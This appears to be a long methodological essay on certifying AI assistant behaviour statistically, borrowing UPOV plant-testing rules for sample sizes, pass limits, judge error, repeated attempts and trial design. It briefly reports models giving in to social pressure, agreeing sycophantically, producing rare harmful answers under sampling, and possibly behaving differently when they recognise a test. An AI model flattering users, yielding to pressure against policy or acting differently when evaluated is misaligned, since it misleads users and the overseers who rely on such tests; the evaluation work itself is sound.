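Every run should start a new conversation, because runs that share one are not separate trials. In *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, Lee and Park (2026) gave models decision problems in Korean and then put each model's own previous answer back into the prompt. The models reversed their decisions at rates ranging from 0.01 to 0.85.

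Suppose the battery has 40 situations, five paraphrases of each, and ten runs per paraphrase. The resulting 2,000 answers are not independent, because an assistant that misapplies the policy to an order that arrived in two parcels will probably do so in every paraphrase. Similarly, 50 leaves from each of 40 plants give a botanist much less information than one leaf from each of 2,000 plants.

A standard formula from survey statistics gives the effective number of independent answers:

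effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of answers and m is the number per situation. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how much more alike answers to the same situation are than answers to different ones. It is 0 if they are no more alike and 1 if all answers to the same situation are identical. With an invented ρ of 0.3, the 2,000 answers give about as much information as 2,000 / 15.7, or 127, independent answers. Running every paraphrase a thousand times instead of ten would raise that only to 133, whereas doubling the number of situations would raise it to about 255. The formula simplifies by treating a new paraphrase and a new run as the same kind of repeat, but it correctly shows that adding situations should take priority over adding runs.

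Lin (2027) argues in *From Prompts to Constructs* that, in psychology experiments on language models, researchers who analyse 1,000 answers from one model as if they came from 1,000 people get misleadingly narrow margins of error. Repeated answers to one fixed request can be independent draws for estimating how often a behaviour occurs on that request, but they are a poor basis for a claim about requests in general.

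Paraphrases are still necessary, because one wording can mislead. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, tested 15 small open models on multiple-choice questions, varying the wording of the instructions and the order of the options. They calculated the reliability of each question's measured difficulty, meaning the share of the differences between questions that would reappear under other wordings and orders. With a single combination of wording and order, it was at most 0.65 for any model. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average over K combinations:

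reliability of the average = Kr / (1 + (K − 1)r)

Here r is the reliability of one combination. If r is 0.65, averaging over four combinations raises the reliability to 0.88. The improvement has a limit, because one wording can make every question easier, and adding questions with the same wording doesn't remove that shift. Li and Ni therefore tested every model with the same set of wordings.

They also had to decide which variations to average over. Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points when the prompt contained no worked examples and lost by 16.6 points when it contained two. Averaging over those settings would hide the reversal. Their rule is to average over a variation only if they won't mention it in the reported result. The refund battery can follow the same rule by averaging over customers' phrasings and, if the certificate mentions sad stories, reporting results separately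 for requests with and without one.

### Null tests and judge error

Before comparing two versions, examiners need to know how much the results for a single version vary. They can measure this with a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model. Suppose the shop runs its battery twice on the current assistant and finds forbidden approvals of 2.1 and 2.7 per cent (invented figures). If a retrained version then scores 2.9 per cent against 2.4 for the old one, the shop has no good reason to think anything has changed. A single pair of runs gives only a rough estimate of the noise, so it is better to repeat the comparison or to split one large set of answers at random many times.

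*Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) used a split of this kind, randomly dividing 50 answers per question from one model, Qwen3-8B, into two halves. On each of six benchmarks, the questions' success rates in the two halves had a rank correlation of at least 0.85. The wording stayed the same, so this test measured only variation from random sampling.

Li and Ni ran a harsher test, comparing each model with itself on two different halves of the wordings and option orders, so any winner was false. When they averaged results across the settings with and without worked examples, they found a false winner in 18.7 per cent of splits. When they required the same clear winner in both settings, the rate fell to 3.6 per cent. A null test should therefore vary whatever will vary in the real comparison. If the shop rewrites its test messages between versions, a null test that keeps them fixed will underestimate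 the noise.

When a judge model scores the answers, some of the variation in scores comes from the judge and some from the tested model. To separate them, examiners can have the judge score the same answers twice, then run the tested model again and score the new answers. Only the judge's variation affects the first comparison, while both kinds affect the second. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, 2026) did this with records of AI agents' work. On one of ten dimensions, two scores for the same record differed by 0.04 on average, and scores for two runs of the same agent differed by 0.12. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, their variances add, so the judge contributed about a ninth of the total variance (0.04² / 0.12²). On another dimension, two scores for the same record differed by 0.13 and scores for two runs by only 0.11, so the judge's variation could account for all the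 apparent difference between runs.

A judge's scores can also be repeatable but biased. On the dimension where the judge's two scores differed by only 0.04, scores from a different judge differed by 0.16, although Shi had only ten pairs to compare. Scoring the same answers twice can't reveal a bias that affects both scores, so examiners also need a second judge or a human check.

A test can be unreliable even with an excellent judge. *Explain Your Code* (2026) describes an AI system that examines students orally about their programs. Its grading model scored 50 fixed transcripts five times each, with an intraclass correlation of 0.978. But a second exam would have brought different questions and answers, and the study doesn't estimate how reliable a single exam is. For the refund assistant, the equivalent check is a second battery with new situations of the same kind.

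### What existing batteries have found

Parikh's assays show that a battery of tests can be cheap to run. Each assay gives every model the same fixed, public prompt or scene. The API tests cost a median of three cents per model, and the coding-agent tests cost about two dollars per set-up.

The scoring method depends on how much interpretation a behaviour needs. If the prompt restricts the reply to one word or a yes or no, a program checks for an exact text match. For open replies, a person reads a sample and writes a codebook, which judge models from several companies then apply. A person also codes some of the replies without seeing the models' codes, as a check. For coding agents, software records what the agent did and compares that with what it said. The refund shop can use this last method for forbidden approvals, because its order log doesn't depend on what the assistant reports.

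Parikh reports four main findings:

- Models converge on the same arbitrary answers. Asked to pick a word, 27 of 44 models answered "serendipity" at least once in four tries.
- Adding "right?" to a statement changed how often models endorsed it by anything from +32 to −32 percentage points across 45 models. Newer models tended to resist the request for agreement.
- When users applied social pressure, for example by begging for a backdated doctor's note, the oldest third of 38 models gave in 43 per cent of the time. Models released since mid-2025 gave in 23 per cent of the time. The manner of holding firm or giving in varied by company: Anthropic's models more often named the user's feelings and offered an alternative, and Google's more often cited their own nature or rules.
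- Coding agents differed sharply in whether they told a user that the documentation contradicted a claim. Claude Code never went along silently in six replies, while Codex did so every time.

The judge models agreed with the human check at a kappa of 0.80 to 0.87 for most of the codes behind the social-pressure findings. The exception was self-citation, at 0.54, so the finding about Google's models citing their own nature or rules is less secure than the others.

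The result for "right?" may not hold for paraphrases. Replacing that word with "maybe?" raised agreement above the neutral wording in all 45 models, by 19.6 points on average. The shop therefore shouldn't assume that a customer who writes "I can still return these, right?" is testing the same thing as one who writes "maybe I can still return these?" Parikh used only one wording for each behaviour and three runs for each coding scenario, which is enough to find behaviours worth testing but too little for a certificate. Public prompts can also enter the training data of later models, so a lasting battery needs some new scenes.

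A model that looks nearly perfect on a single try can score lower when it has to be right across repeated tries and related questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions form families of four, each with an original and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the related questions.

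A single-try score doesn't show whether a model's errors are random or concentrated in certain families of questions. Suppose two models each answer 97 per cent of questions correctly. The first makes errors at random, so it answers all four questions in a family correctly about 89 per cent of the time (0.97⁴). The second always fails the same 3 per cent of families and never fails the others, so it answers all four correctly in 97 per cent of families and is the more consistent model.

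The exam probably overstates how often these models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, which makes the results less relevant to an assistant that mostly reads text. But the gap between single and repeated tries is a good reason for the shop to record every run separately, rather than only an average for the whole battery.

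### Whether AI traits are stable enough to measure

Some psychologists doubt that language models have stable traits that a test could measure. Lin reviews the evidence, much of it from studies that gave models questionnaires designed for people. Models have agreed both that they are extroverts and that they are introverts. In one study of moral dilemmas, changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences. People's answers to personality questionnaires form groups of related answers, but models' answers fit these groups poorly. The questionnaires also do not always predict behaviour. For example, a model may score low on extraversion and then write highly extraverted responses to open-ended scenarios.

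Models may answer a well-known questionnaire consistently because they saw it in training, and Lin notes that their coherence can disappear when the phrasing is less familiar. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compares models with people who answered the same personality item twice. People repeated their answer about 73 per cent of the time, and the models ranged from 54 to 99 per cent. One model, Scout, would have scored well on a test of repetition alone because it repeated its answers more often than people did, but it also endorsed more pairs of opposing statements.

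Lin's reply to this evidence is to develop measures for models instead of borrowing them from people. Some attempts have worked better than the borrowed questionnaires. Ye and colleagues inferred models' values from freely written text and largely recovered the structure that a standard theory of values predicts. Ma and colleagues measured models' positive or negative associations with 5,000 neutral words, and the scores correlated at more than 0.85 with the sentiment of text the models later wrote. These results cover a narrow set of traits, but they suggest that the questionnaires caused at least some of the instability.

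A certificate can avoid part of the objection by naming behaviours instead of traits, just as a wheat examiner can record stem length without a theory of vigour. "Approved 2 per cent of the forbidden refunds in this battery" (an invented result) doesn't imply that the assistant has a generous personality. The rest of the objection still applies, because the shop wants to predict what the assistant will do with messages that aren't in the battery. If changing a label can reverse a moral preference, a small change in a customer's message might reverse a refund decision. The shop can test this by holding back some situations and paraphrases, predicting their approval rates from the rest of the battery, and checking the predictions. If the predictions fail, the certificate should cover only the tested requests, or the shop should choose a different characteristic.

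## Deciding how many trials to run and how many deviations to allow

With a set of test requests and a calibrated scorer, the shop can count how often its assistant approves a forbidden refund. It still has to decide how many requests to send and how many forbidden approvals to allow before the assistant fails the test. UPOV sets the same two numbers for plants with a short calculation. The calculation works unchanged for software, but the shop should probably use it the other way round.

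### The off-type test

Suppose a share p of all the plants of a variety are off-types, and an examiner picks n plants at random. The chance that i particular plants are off-types and the rest are normal is pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ. There are C(n, i) ways to choose which i plants those are, where C(n, i) = n! / (i!(n − i)!). If the test allows up to k off-types, the chance of passing is the sum over every permitted count:

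P(pass) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from 0 to k

In UPOV's standard case, the examiner checks 100 plants and allows three off-types. The population standard, meaning the highest share of off-types that would be acceptable if examiners could check every plant, is 1 per cent. For a variety at exactly that level, the chance of finding no off-types is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6 per cent. The chances of finding one, two and three are 37.0, 18.5 and 6.1 per cent. Adding all four gives the variety a 98 per cent chance of passing.

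The examiner allows three off-types in 100 plants, even though the standard is 1 per cent, so that varieties exactly at the standard rarely fail by chance. UPOV sets an acceptance probability, the minimum chance that such a variety passes, and here it is 95 per cent. Allowing only one off-type would fail about a quarter of these varieties, and allowing two would pass 92 per cent, so three is the smallest number that meets the requirement.

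The same scheme accepts 86 per cent of varieties with 2 per cent off-types, 26 per cent of those with 5 per cent, and 1 per cent of those with 10 per cent. So a variety with twice the permitted share of off-types will usually pass. The scheme fixes the risk of rejecting a good variety, and the sample size then determines the risk of accepting a bad one.

UPOV's tables allow three off-types for any sample from 83 to 137 plants. With 137 plants, a variety that just meets the standard passes 95 per cent of the time, while one with 2 per cent off-types passes 71 per cent of the time and one with 5 per cent passes 8 per cent of the time. UPOV therefore advises using the largest sample in each range. Very small samples are close to useless. With six plants, one permitted off-type and a standard of 2 per cent, a variety with 20 per cent off-types passes 66 per cent of the time.

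### Which mistake to guard against

UPOV's choice makes sense for plants, because wrongly rejecting a variety wastes years of a breeder's work, while a few extra odd plants in a wheat field do a farmer little harm.

For an AI certificate, by contrast, accepting a bad system usually does more harm than failing a good one. If a good model fails by chance, its developer can pay for a larger trial and have the result within days. But a customer who relies on a wrongly issued certificate may not discover the mistake until the system has made thousands of bad decisions. The certificate's rules should therefore fix the risk of accepting a bad system, and the test centre should then choose a sample large enough that good systems usually pass.

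A strict test is not always the better choice. If the characteristic is whether replies open with an apology, a wrong certificate harms hardly anyone, so UPOV's version is good enough. A strict test can also delay a correction that customers need.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, turns this judgement into a formula. Let L be the loss from deploying an unsafe model divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay, and let O be the odds, before testing, that the model is unsafe. Deployment is worthwhile only if the test result multiplies those odds by 1/(L × O) or less. If an unsafe deployment is 100 times as bad as a delay and the odds start even, the test result must reduce them at least a hundredfold. If an unsafe model fails 1 per cent of the time and a safe one 0.5 per cent, that takes 915 trials without a failure. The formula still requires estimates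 of L and O, and people will disagree about both, but it seems better to have that argument before the trial.

### The refund assistant, the other way round

Suppose the shop wants good evidence that forbidden approvals happen in fewer than 1 per cent of the cases where the policy forbids a refund. The simplest test allows no deviations at all. An assistant with a true rate of p gets through n independent trials without one with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The shop wants that probability to be at most 5 per cent when p is 1 per cent, so

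n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1

which means 299 trials. For a limit of 1 in 1,000 the answer is 2,995, and for 1 in 10,000 it is 29,956. A handy approximation is that n clean trials put the rate below 3/n with 95 per cent confidence.

This test often fails good systems. An assistant with a true deviation rate of 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the limit, has only a 74 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without a deviation. Running more trials and allowing a few deviations reduces this problem. With 773 trials and three deviations allowed, an assistant at the 1 per cent limit still has only a 5 per cent chance of passing, but one at 0.1 per cent has a 99 per cent chance.

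| True rate of deviations | 3 allowed in 100 (UPOV) | 0 allowed in 299 | 3 allowed in 773 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | over 99% pass | 74% | 99% |
| 0.5% | over 99% | 22% | 46% |
| 1% | 98% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 86% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 26% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The 1 per cent figure means different things in different columns. In UPOV's scheme, a variety with 1 per cent off-types should pass. In the other two columns, 1 per cent is the lowest rate at which a system should fail. An AI certificate needs both a rate at which a system should nearly always pass and a higher rate at which it should nearly always fail.

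The invented assistant wrongly approves about 2 in 100 forbidden refunds, so it would almost certainly fail either of the stricter tests, as it should. If the shop decided in advance to accept any error rate below 4 per cent, it could run 650 trials and allow 17 deviations. An assistant with an error rate of 4 per cent would then pass less than 5 per cent of the time, while the invented assistant would pass about 90 per cent of the time.

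"95 per cent confidence" means that a system at the limit would pass at most 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean that a system that passed has a 95 per cent chance of being good. Suppose 100 systems take the 299-trial test, of which 90 are bad, with a true deviation rate of 1 per cent, and ten are good, with a rate of 0.1 per cent. On average, about 4.5 of the bad systems and 7.4 of the good ones pass, so more than a third of the certificates go to bad systems. This is why Kaur's formula includes the odds before testing.

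All these figures assume independent trials, so ten paraphrases of one situation provide less evidence than ten separate situations. The examiners must also define a trial. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports four harmful cases among 328 prompts, each of which the model answered five times. The card gives the failure rate per prompt, so readers can't work out the rate per answer, which matters more to users. A hundred messages from an expert count as one trial if each depends on the reply to the last.

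### Stopping early and combining two cycles

Examiners can save effort by checking part of the sample first. In an example from UPOV, they start with 20 of the 100 plants. If they find no off-types, the variety passes, and if they find more than three, it fails. Otherwise they check all 100 and apply the usual limit of three. A variety with off-types at the 1 per cent standard has an 82 per cent chance of passing after the first 20 plants.

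Testing a sub-sample first, however, makes a variety with too many off-types more likely to pass. By the binomial formula, a variety with 5 per cent off-types has a 36 per cent chance of showing none among 20 plants. Its overall chance of passing rises from 26 to 46 per cent, and for a variety with 10 per cent off-types the chance rises from 1 to 13 per cent. UPOV tells examiners to choose limits that give the sub-sample and the full sample comparable error rates, but the rates in its own example are not very close.

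Early rejection is much safer. In another of UPOV's schemes, examiners grow 60 plants in each of two years. They reject the variety after the first year if they find more than two off-types. Otherwise they test it for a second year and accept it if the two-year total is three or fewer. A variety with 5 per cent off-types passes 13 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent in a single test of 120 plants with three allowed. The risk of rejecting a variety at the 1 per cent standard rises only from 3 to 4 per cent. For the refund assistant, the test centre could likewise stop as soon as the count exceeds the limit, because more trials can't lower the count. Stopping early to issue a certificate would need a separate calculation.

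When a trial has two full growing cycles, the results may conflict. UPOV describes three rules:

- Judge each cycle separately, and run a third if one passes and the other fails.
- Judge each cycle separately, but if they conflict, compare the combined count with the limit for the combined sample.
- Ignore the separate results and use only the combined count.

In UPOV's example, each cycle has 50 plants with two off-types allowed, and the combined sample of 100 has three allowed.

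| Off-types in the two cycles | Third cycle if they conflict | Combined count if they conflict | Combined count always |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | pass | pass | pass |
| 2 and 2 | pass | pass | fail |
| 0 and 3 | third cycle | pass | pass |
| 1 and 3 | third cycle | fail | fail |

Counts of 2 and 2 pass under the first two rules because neither cycle exceeds its own limit, but they fail under the third because four off-types in 100 plants are too many. A variety at the 1 per cent standard passes at least 98 per cent of the time under all three rules, so the choice hardly matters for it. A variety with 5 per cent off-types passes 56 per cent of the time under the first rule, 33 per cent under the second and 26 per cent under the third. The test centre has to fix the rule beforehand, because an applicant who could pick it after seeing the counts would pick a favourable one. For an AI certificate,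 the third rule is the best of these because it rejects the most bad systems and very few good ones.

UPOV warns examiners not to combine cycles that used different lots of plant material, and a test centre should likewise not pool results from two versions of a model. UPOV also says that if an off-type is common in one cycle and absent from the next, examiners should find out whether the conditions or chance caused the difference. For a model, ten forbidden approvals on Monday and none on Tuesday would suggest that somebody had changed the system instructions overnight.

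### Private rehearsals and repeated attempts

Breeders can run the official test privately before they apply. In *The Conditional Probability of Passing a Test for Uniformity*, Hobson and Fyfe (1968) consider an office that examines 300 plants and fails a variety with more than three off-types. They point out that an applicant can calculate the chance of passing from the result of a preliminary test of the same kind.

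A simple version of the calculation treats every off-type rate as equally likely before the rehearsal. After a rehearsal on 300 plants with no off-types, the chance of passing the official test is about 94 per cent. With one off-type, it is 81 per cent. With three, the most that would pass, it is about 50 per cent, so a breeder who barely passes the rehearsal would be wise to improve the variety before applying.

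Private rehearsals do no harm if the official test uses new requests. Suppose a developer has 20 candidate models, all with a true deviation rate of 1 per cent, and submits the one that did best in private. Its better result was luck, so its chance of completing 299 new trials without a deviation is still 5 per cent. But if the official test repeats the private requests, the developer can choose or train a model to suit them. For this reason, Kaur recommends that independent bodies restrict access to some test requests.

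Repeated official attempts are a bigger problem. An assistant at the 1 per cent limit has a 5 per cent chance of passing each time, so its chance of passing at least once is 23 per cent in five attempts, 40 per cent in ten and 51 per cent in fourteen. To make fourteen attempts, a wheat breeder has to wait for fourteen harvests or pay for many plots, while a developer could run them in an afternoon, at 299 trials each. The slowness of plants gives plant offices some protection against repeated attempts, and an AI test centre needs a rule that does the same.

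One possible rule is to keep all the results. If the same version is submitted again, its earlier deviations still count, and the limit is the one for the enlarged sample, provided the test centre has worked out the error rates of the whole sequence in advance. Another rule is to divide the permitted risk among the attempts, with 2.5 per cent for the first, 1.25 per cent for the second, and half the previous share for each later one, so that the total never exceeds 5 per cent. With no deviations allowed, the first attempt would need 368 trials and the second 437.

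Developers can easily evade either rule if a trivial round of fine-tuning creates a new version with a clean record. The test centre should therefore count attempts per product, at least until the developer shows that it has changed something relevant to the failure. Kaur also proposes that developers register the behaviours, the rates they want to detect, the sampling method and the pass mark in advance. A public register of these plans would show how many failures came before a pass.

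### Testing many behaviours at once

Under UPOV's rule, when examiners check all the characteristics on the same plants, a plant that is odd in three ways counts as one off-type. When they use separate samples, the variety has to pass on every sample. Wheat examiners, for example, look at 2,000 plants for some characteristics and at parts taken from 100 plants for others.

Requiring a pass on every behaviour doesn't increase the risk for customers, because an assistant that approves too many forbidden refunds must still pass the refund test, and its chance of doing so is at most 5 per cent. But the requirement does make good assistants more likely to fail. Suppose a test centre examines 20 behaviours separately, and an assistant's true deviation rate is 0.1 per cent on each. If the results are independent and each test has 299 trials with no deviations allowed, the assistant's chance of passing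 all 20 is 0.74²⁰, or about a quarter of 1 per cent. With 773 trials and three deviations allowed for each behaviour, the chance is about 85 per cent.

A single count of all deviations takes less work, but an answer that reveals another customer's address would count the same as one that doesn't mention the returns label. A single count also needs a looser limit, because 20 behaviours that each go wrong in 0.1 per cent of answers can produce deviations in up to 2 per cent of them. It seems better to test each serious behaviour separately and count the trivial ones together.

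Customers' risk grows if the developer can choose which behaviours to report after seeing the results. If 20 behaviours are at the limit and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing its test, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass, and the developer could then advertise it.

### When the scorer makes mistakes

The judge model that looks for hints of an exception makes mistakes. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to certify a failure rate despite such mistakes, using a test that limits the risk of certifying a bad system. The paper calls certifying a bad system a Type I error, whereas UPOV uses that term for rejecting a good variety.

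The method needs a small set of answers that people have labelled and a much larger set that only the judge has labelled. From the small set, the examiners estimate the judge's true positive rate (TPR), the share of real failures that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of good answers that it flags wrongly. If the highest acceptable failure rate is α, the judge should flag this share of answers from a system exactly at the limit:

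α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

The examiners then set the pass mark below α′ to allow for chance variation in the large set and for uncertainty about both of the judge's error rates.

For example, in the invented calibration, the hint judge has a TPR of 60 per cent (6 of 10 hints) and an FPR of 1.6 per cent (8 of 490 other refusals). Suppose the shop will accept hints in up to 5 per cent of refusals and has the judge read 10,000 of them. The judge would flag about 4.6 per cent of refusals from a system at that limit. After the correction, the pass mark is about 3.0 per cent flagged, and the assistant needs a true hint rate of about 2.3 per cent to have an even chance of passing.

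Nearly two-thirds of the uncertainty behind that correction comes from having only ten real hints in the calibration set, and less than 5 per cent comes from the 10,000 judged refusals. Having the judge read another million refusals would therefore barely help. The shop should pay people to find and label more hints.

If the limit is 1 per cent, this judge is too inaccurate to use for certification. The pass mark would be 1.2 per cent, but the judge flags 1.6 per cent of refusals even when none contains a hint, so a perfect assistant would normally fail.

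Feng and colleagues tried the method on two sets of toxic or hateful comments and one set of chatbot answers, and it kept the risk of wrongly certifying a system near the intended 5 per cent. With a good judge, it also rejected fewer systems that should have passed than a test using only the human labels did, but with a poor judge it could perform worse than that test. The formula relies on a bell-curve approximation that may be inaccurate for rare failures or tiny calibration sets, so the figures for the hint judge are rough. If the shop uses the same labelled answers to choose among several judges and to calibrate the chosen one, it has to correct for that too, for instance by dividing the permitted risk by the number of judges it tried.

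### Failures too rare to count

Suppose the shop receives 200,000 requests a year (an invented figure) that its policy forbids. If the assistant wrongly approved 1 in 10,000 of them, it would make about 20 such mistakes a year, and the shop might not care. If each mistake disclosed a customer's address, 20 a year could be far too many, and the shop would need about 30,000 trials without a failure just to show that the rate was no higher than 1 in 10,000.

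Most existing tests are much smaller. Kaur calculates that a model with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would have a 59 per cent chance of completing AdvBench, a well-known set of 520 harmful requests, without a failure. At 1 in 10,000, the chance would be 95 per cent. A clean run of 520 still shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below 0.57 per cent, and a certificate should state that bound instead of reporting that the examiners found no failures. The lower bound after a clean run is zero, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes of the standard exact method.

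Asking each question once also hides failures that random sampling produces only occasionally. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority of 20 answers for 92.5 per cent of prompts, and the majority of three matched it for 95 per cent. Three answers may therefore be enough to learn what a model usually does, but they are unlikely to reveal something it does once in a thousand times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues gave the same model 313 harmful requests. It answered 1.6 per cent of them harmfully when it always chose the most likely next piece of text. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

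Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to find such answers with fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, collect its answers, and weight each one by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the altered one. If the altered model gives a certain harmful answer 50 times as often as the original does, that answer counts as one-fiftieth of a failure. Adding up these fractions and dividing by the number of samples gives an estimate of the original failure rate. With 500 samples they could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000, and they generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain counting. The method requires access to the model's parameters, so a developer or test centre could use it but the shop probably couldn't.

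The estimate also applies only to one wording of one request. In one example, a rewording with nearly the same meaning raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19 per cent.

Finding rare answers that are typical of the original model is still difficult. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for doing so on 21 tasks, using a small model, behaviours that occurred in between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100,000 answers, and a billion labelled answers to check against. No method closely matched the real failures while using little compute. Methods that used little, such as instructing the model to misbehave, produced answers that were a poor match, and giving them more compute soon stopped helping. Fine-tuning on real failures gave a closer match, but someone first has to find those failures by sampling the original model a great many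 times.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of a very rare event from a model's answers, without access to its weights. The method breaks the event into a chain of more common ones and multiplies their probabilities. If one prompt in ten produces an answer longer than some threshold, a tenth of those pass a higher threshold, and so on through four thresholds, the last event has a probability of 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. The search concentrates on prompts that have already passed the previous threshold, and as few as 200 evaluations were enough for an estimate. But the method needs a score that rises gradually towards the failure, such as the length of an answer, and a yes-or-no refund decision doesn't provide one. The prompts also come from an artificial distribution, and Eshra and colleagues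 warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

Forecasting addresses the shop's question more directly. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability p that each test request produces the unwanted behaviour, then rank the requests by the score −log(−log p). Among the riskiest requests, this score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests, so they fit a line to the top ten and extend it. They used 900 requests to forecast the probability for the riskiest of 90,000, and 86 per cent of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true probability.

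A factor of ten is too wide a margin for a pass mark, and in a broader set of these tests the method underestimated the worst request about a third of the time. The method also assumes that future requests will resemble the tested ones, but customers who want a forbidden refund have good reason to try different ones. A forecast like this could help the shop decide which behaviours to test with 30,000 trials, but it shouldn't replace those trials.

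## Setting trial conditions that represent real use

A large sample gives a precise answer only about the conditions in which the examiners collected it. If the shop sends its assistant 30,000 short messages in English, it learns very little about long conversations in Polish. Plant examiners have a similar problem because their results depend on weather and soil. They grow each variety more than once and lay out the plots so that no variety gets all the best ground. Both methods also work for AI models, but a model, unlike wheat, may behave differently when it recognises a test.

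### Independent growing cycles

If one wheat variety is taller than another after a wet summer, the difference may be genetic, or the taller variety may just do well in the wet. A genetic difference should appear again when examiners compare the two varieties in a similar environment but an independent growing cycle. UPOV's *Trial Design and Techniques Used in the Examination of Distinctness* (2022) gives this reasoning, but accepts a single cycle if the differences are very clear or the environment has little influence on them.

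Experts decide from experience whether trials are independent. Field trials sown in successive years count as independent, and so do two greenhouse sowings if enough time passes between them. Fruit trees stay in the ground, so examiners observe the same trees in two successive years. Two trials in the same year can also count if they are far enough apart or their growing conditions differ enough.

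UPOV normally expects tests at one place, but an office may add a second to save a year or to have a reserve if the first trial fails. The office can use the reserve results only if there is no significant variety-by-location interaction. Such an interaction exists when the difference between two varieties changes from one place to another, for example when one is taller in Kent and the other is taller in Angus.

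### A second season for a model

A model's weights don't age, so waiting a year adds nothing by itself. Sending the same 2,000 requests again next month doesn't create an independent occasion either, because the situations are the same. The answers will differ only because of random sampling and perhaps the hardware. Similarly, a wheat examiner who recounted the same plants the next morning would learn how much the counts vary, but not how the weather affects the wheat.

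An independent occasion keeps the certified unit fixed and draws everything around it afresh. For the refund assistant, the second occasion could change:

- the requests, with new situations by writers who have not seen the first set;
- the customers, including some who argue or leave out the order number;
- the state of the tools, such as an order that arrived in two parcels or a lookup that fails at first;
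- the language;
- the length of the conversation before the customer asks for the refund;
- any setting that the certificate allows to vary, including whether the model reasons before it answers, which can change the results a great deal.

UPOV's phrase "similar environment" also suggests that new refund requests should resemble those the shop's customers write. Requests written as sonnets would be independent of the first set but unlike most real ones. Requests from different times of year would be better, because people returning unwanted presents in January write different messages from people returning sandals in August.

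Some behaviours need testing on only one occasion. If the assistant can't accept a photograph of damaged goods, one test should show this. The rate of forbidden approvals depends heavily on what customers write, so it needs to be measured on at least two occasions.

### Randomising and blocking

UPOV explains trial layout with the example of a field that is fertile at the north end and poor at the south. An examiner has four varieties and sixteen plots, in two rows of eight. If varieties A and B fill the northern row and C and D the southern one, A and B will look better even if all four are equally good. Statisticians call the effects of soil and variety confounded, because the examiner can't tell from the results which one caused the difference.

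Assigning varieties to plots at random removes any systematic advantage, but a particular draw can still favour some varieties. In UPOV's example, the draw gives C three of its four plots in the fertile row and D only one. The remedy is to divide the field into four blocks of neighbouring plots, plant each variety once in every block, and randomise the order within each block. Each variety then gets two fertile plots and two poor ones. UPOV also suggests blocking by sowing machine, observer and observation day, and notes that blocking usually costs nothing extra.

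Servers can affect results in an AI trial, as soil does in a field trial. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that scores for one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 percentage points between servers. Two samples from the same model typically differed by about as much, so this could be chance. But rounding differences between chips can change answers, and blocking takes little effort. If the shop tests one model on Monday on one server and another on Friday on a different server, it can't tell whether a gap comes from the models. It should run both models on each server on the same day, with the requests in random order.

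With more than 20 to 40 varieties, blocks become too large to be uniform. UPOV then recommends smaller blocks that each hold only some of the varieties, arranged so that examiners can still compare all of them efficiently. For 100 varieties, it suggests dividing each full set into ten small blocks. If two varieties need an especially close comparison, the examiner can plant them side by side, but this makes comparisons with the rest less precise.

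### A small factorial trial

A factorial trial tests every combination of several conditions. Suppose the shop is choosing between two models, A and B. The shop varies the language (English or Polish), the length of the conversation (one customer message or twenty), and the order-lookup tool (it works on the first try or the second). That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. The shop writes 2,000 situations in which its policy forbids a refund, assigns 250 at random to each combination, and gives all of them to both models.

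In these invented results, the state of the tool made no difference, so each rate combines both states and comes from 500 conversations.

| Condition | Model A: forbidden approvals | Model B: forbidden approvals | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, one message | 2% | 4% | −2 points |
| English, twenty messages | 3% | 5% | −2 points |
| Polish, one message | 2% | 4% | −2 points |
| Polish, twenty messages | 11% | 5% | +6 points |
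| Average | 4.5% | 4.5% | 0 |

The models have identical averages, but model A makes fewer mistakes in three conditions and more than twice as many in the fourth. This is a model-by-condition interaction, like that of a plant variety that does well in Kent and badly in Angus. Changing one condition at a time would have missed it, because model A has little trouble with either Polish or a long conversation alone.

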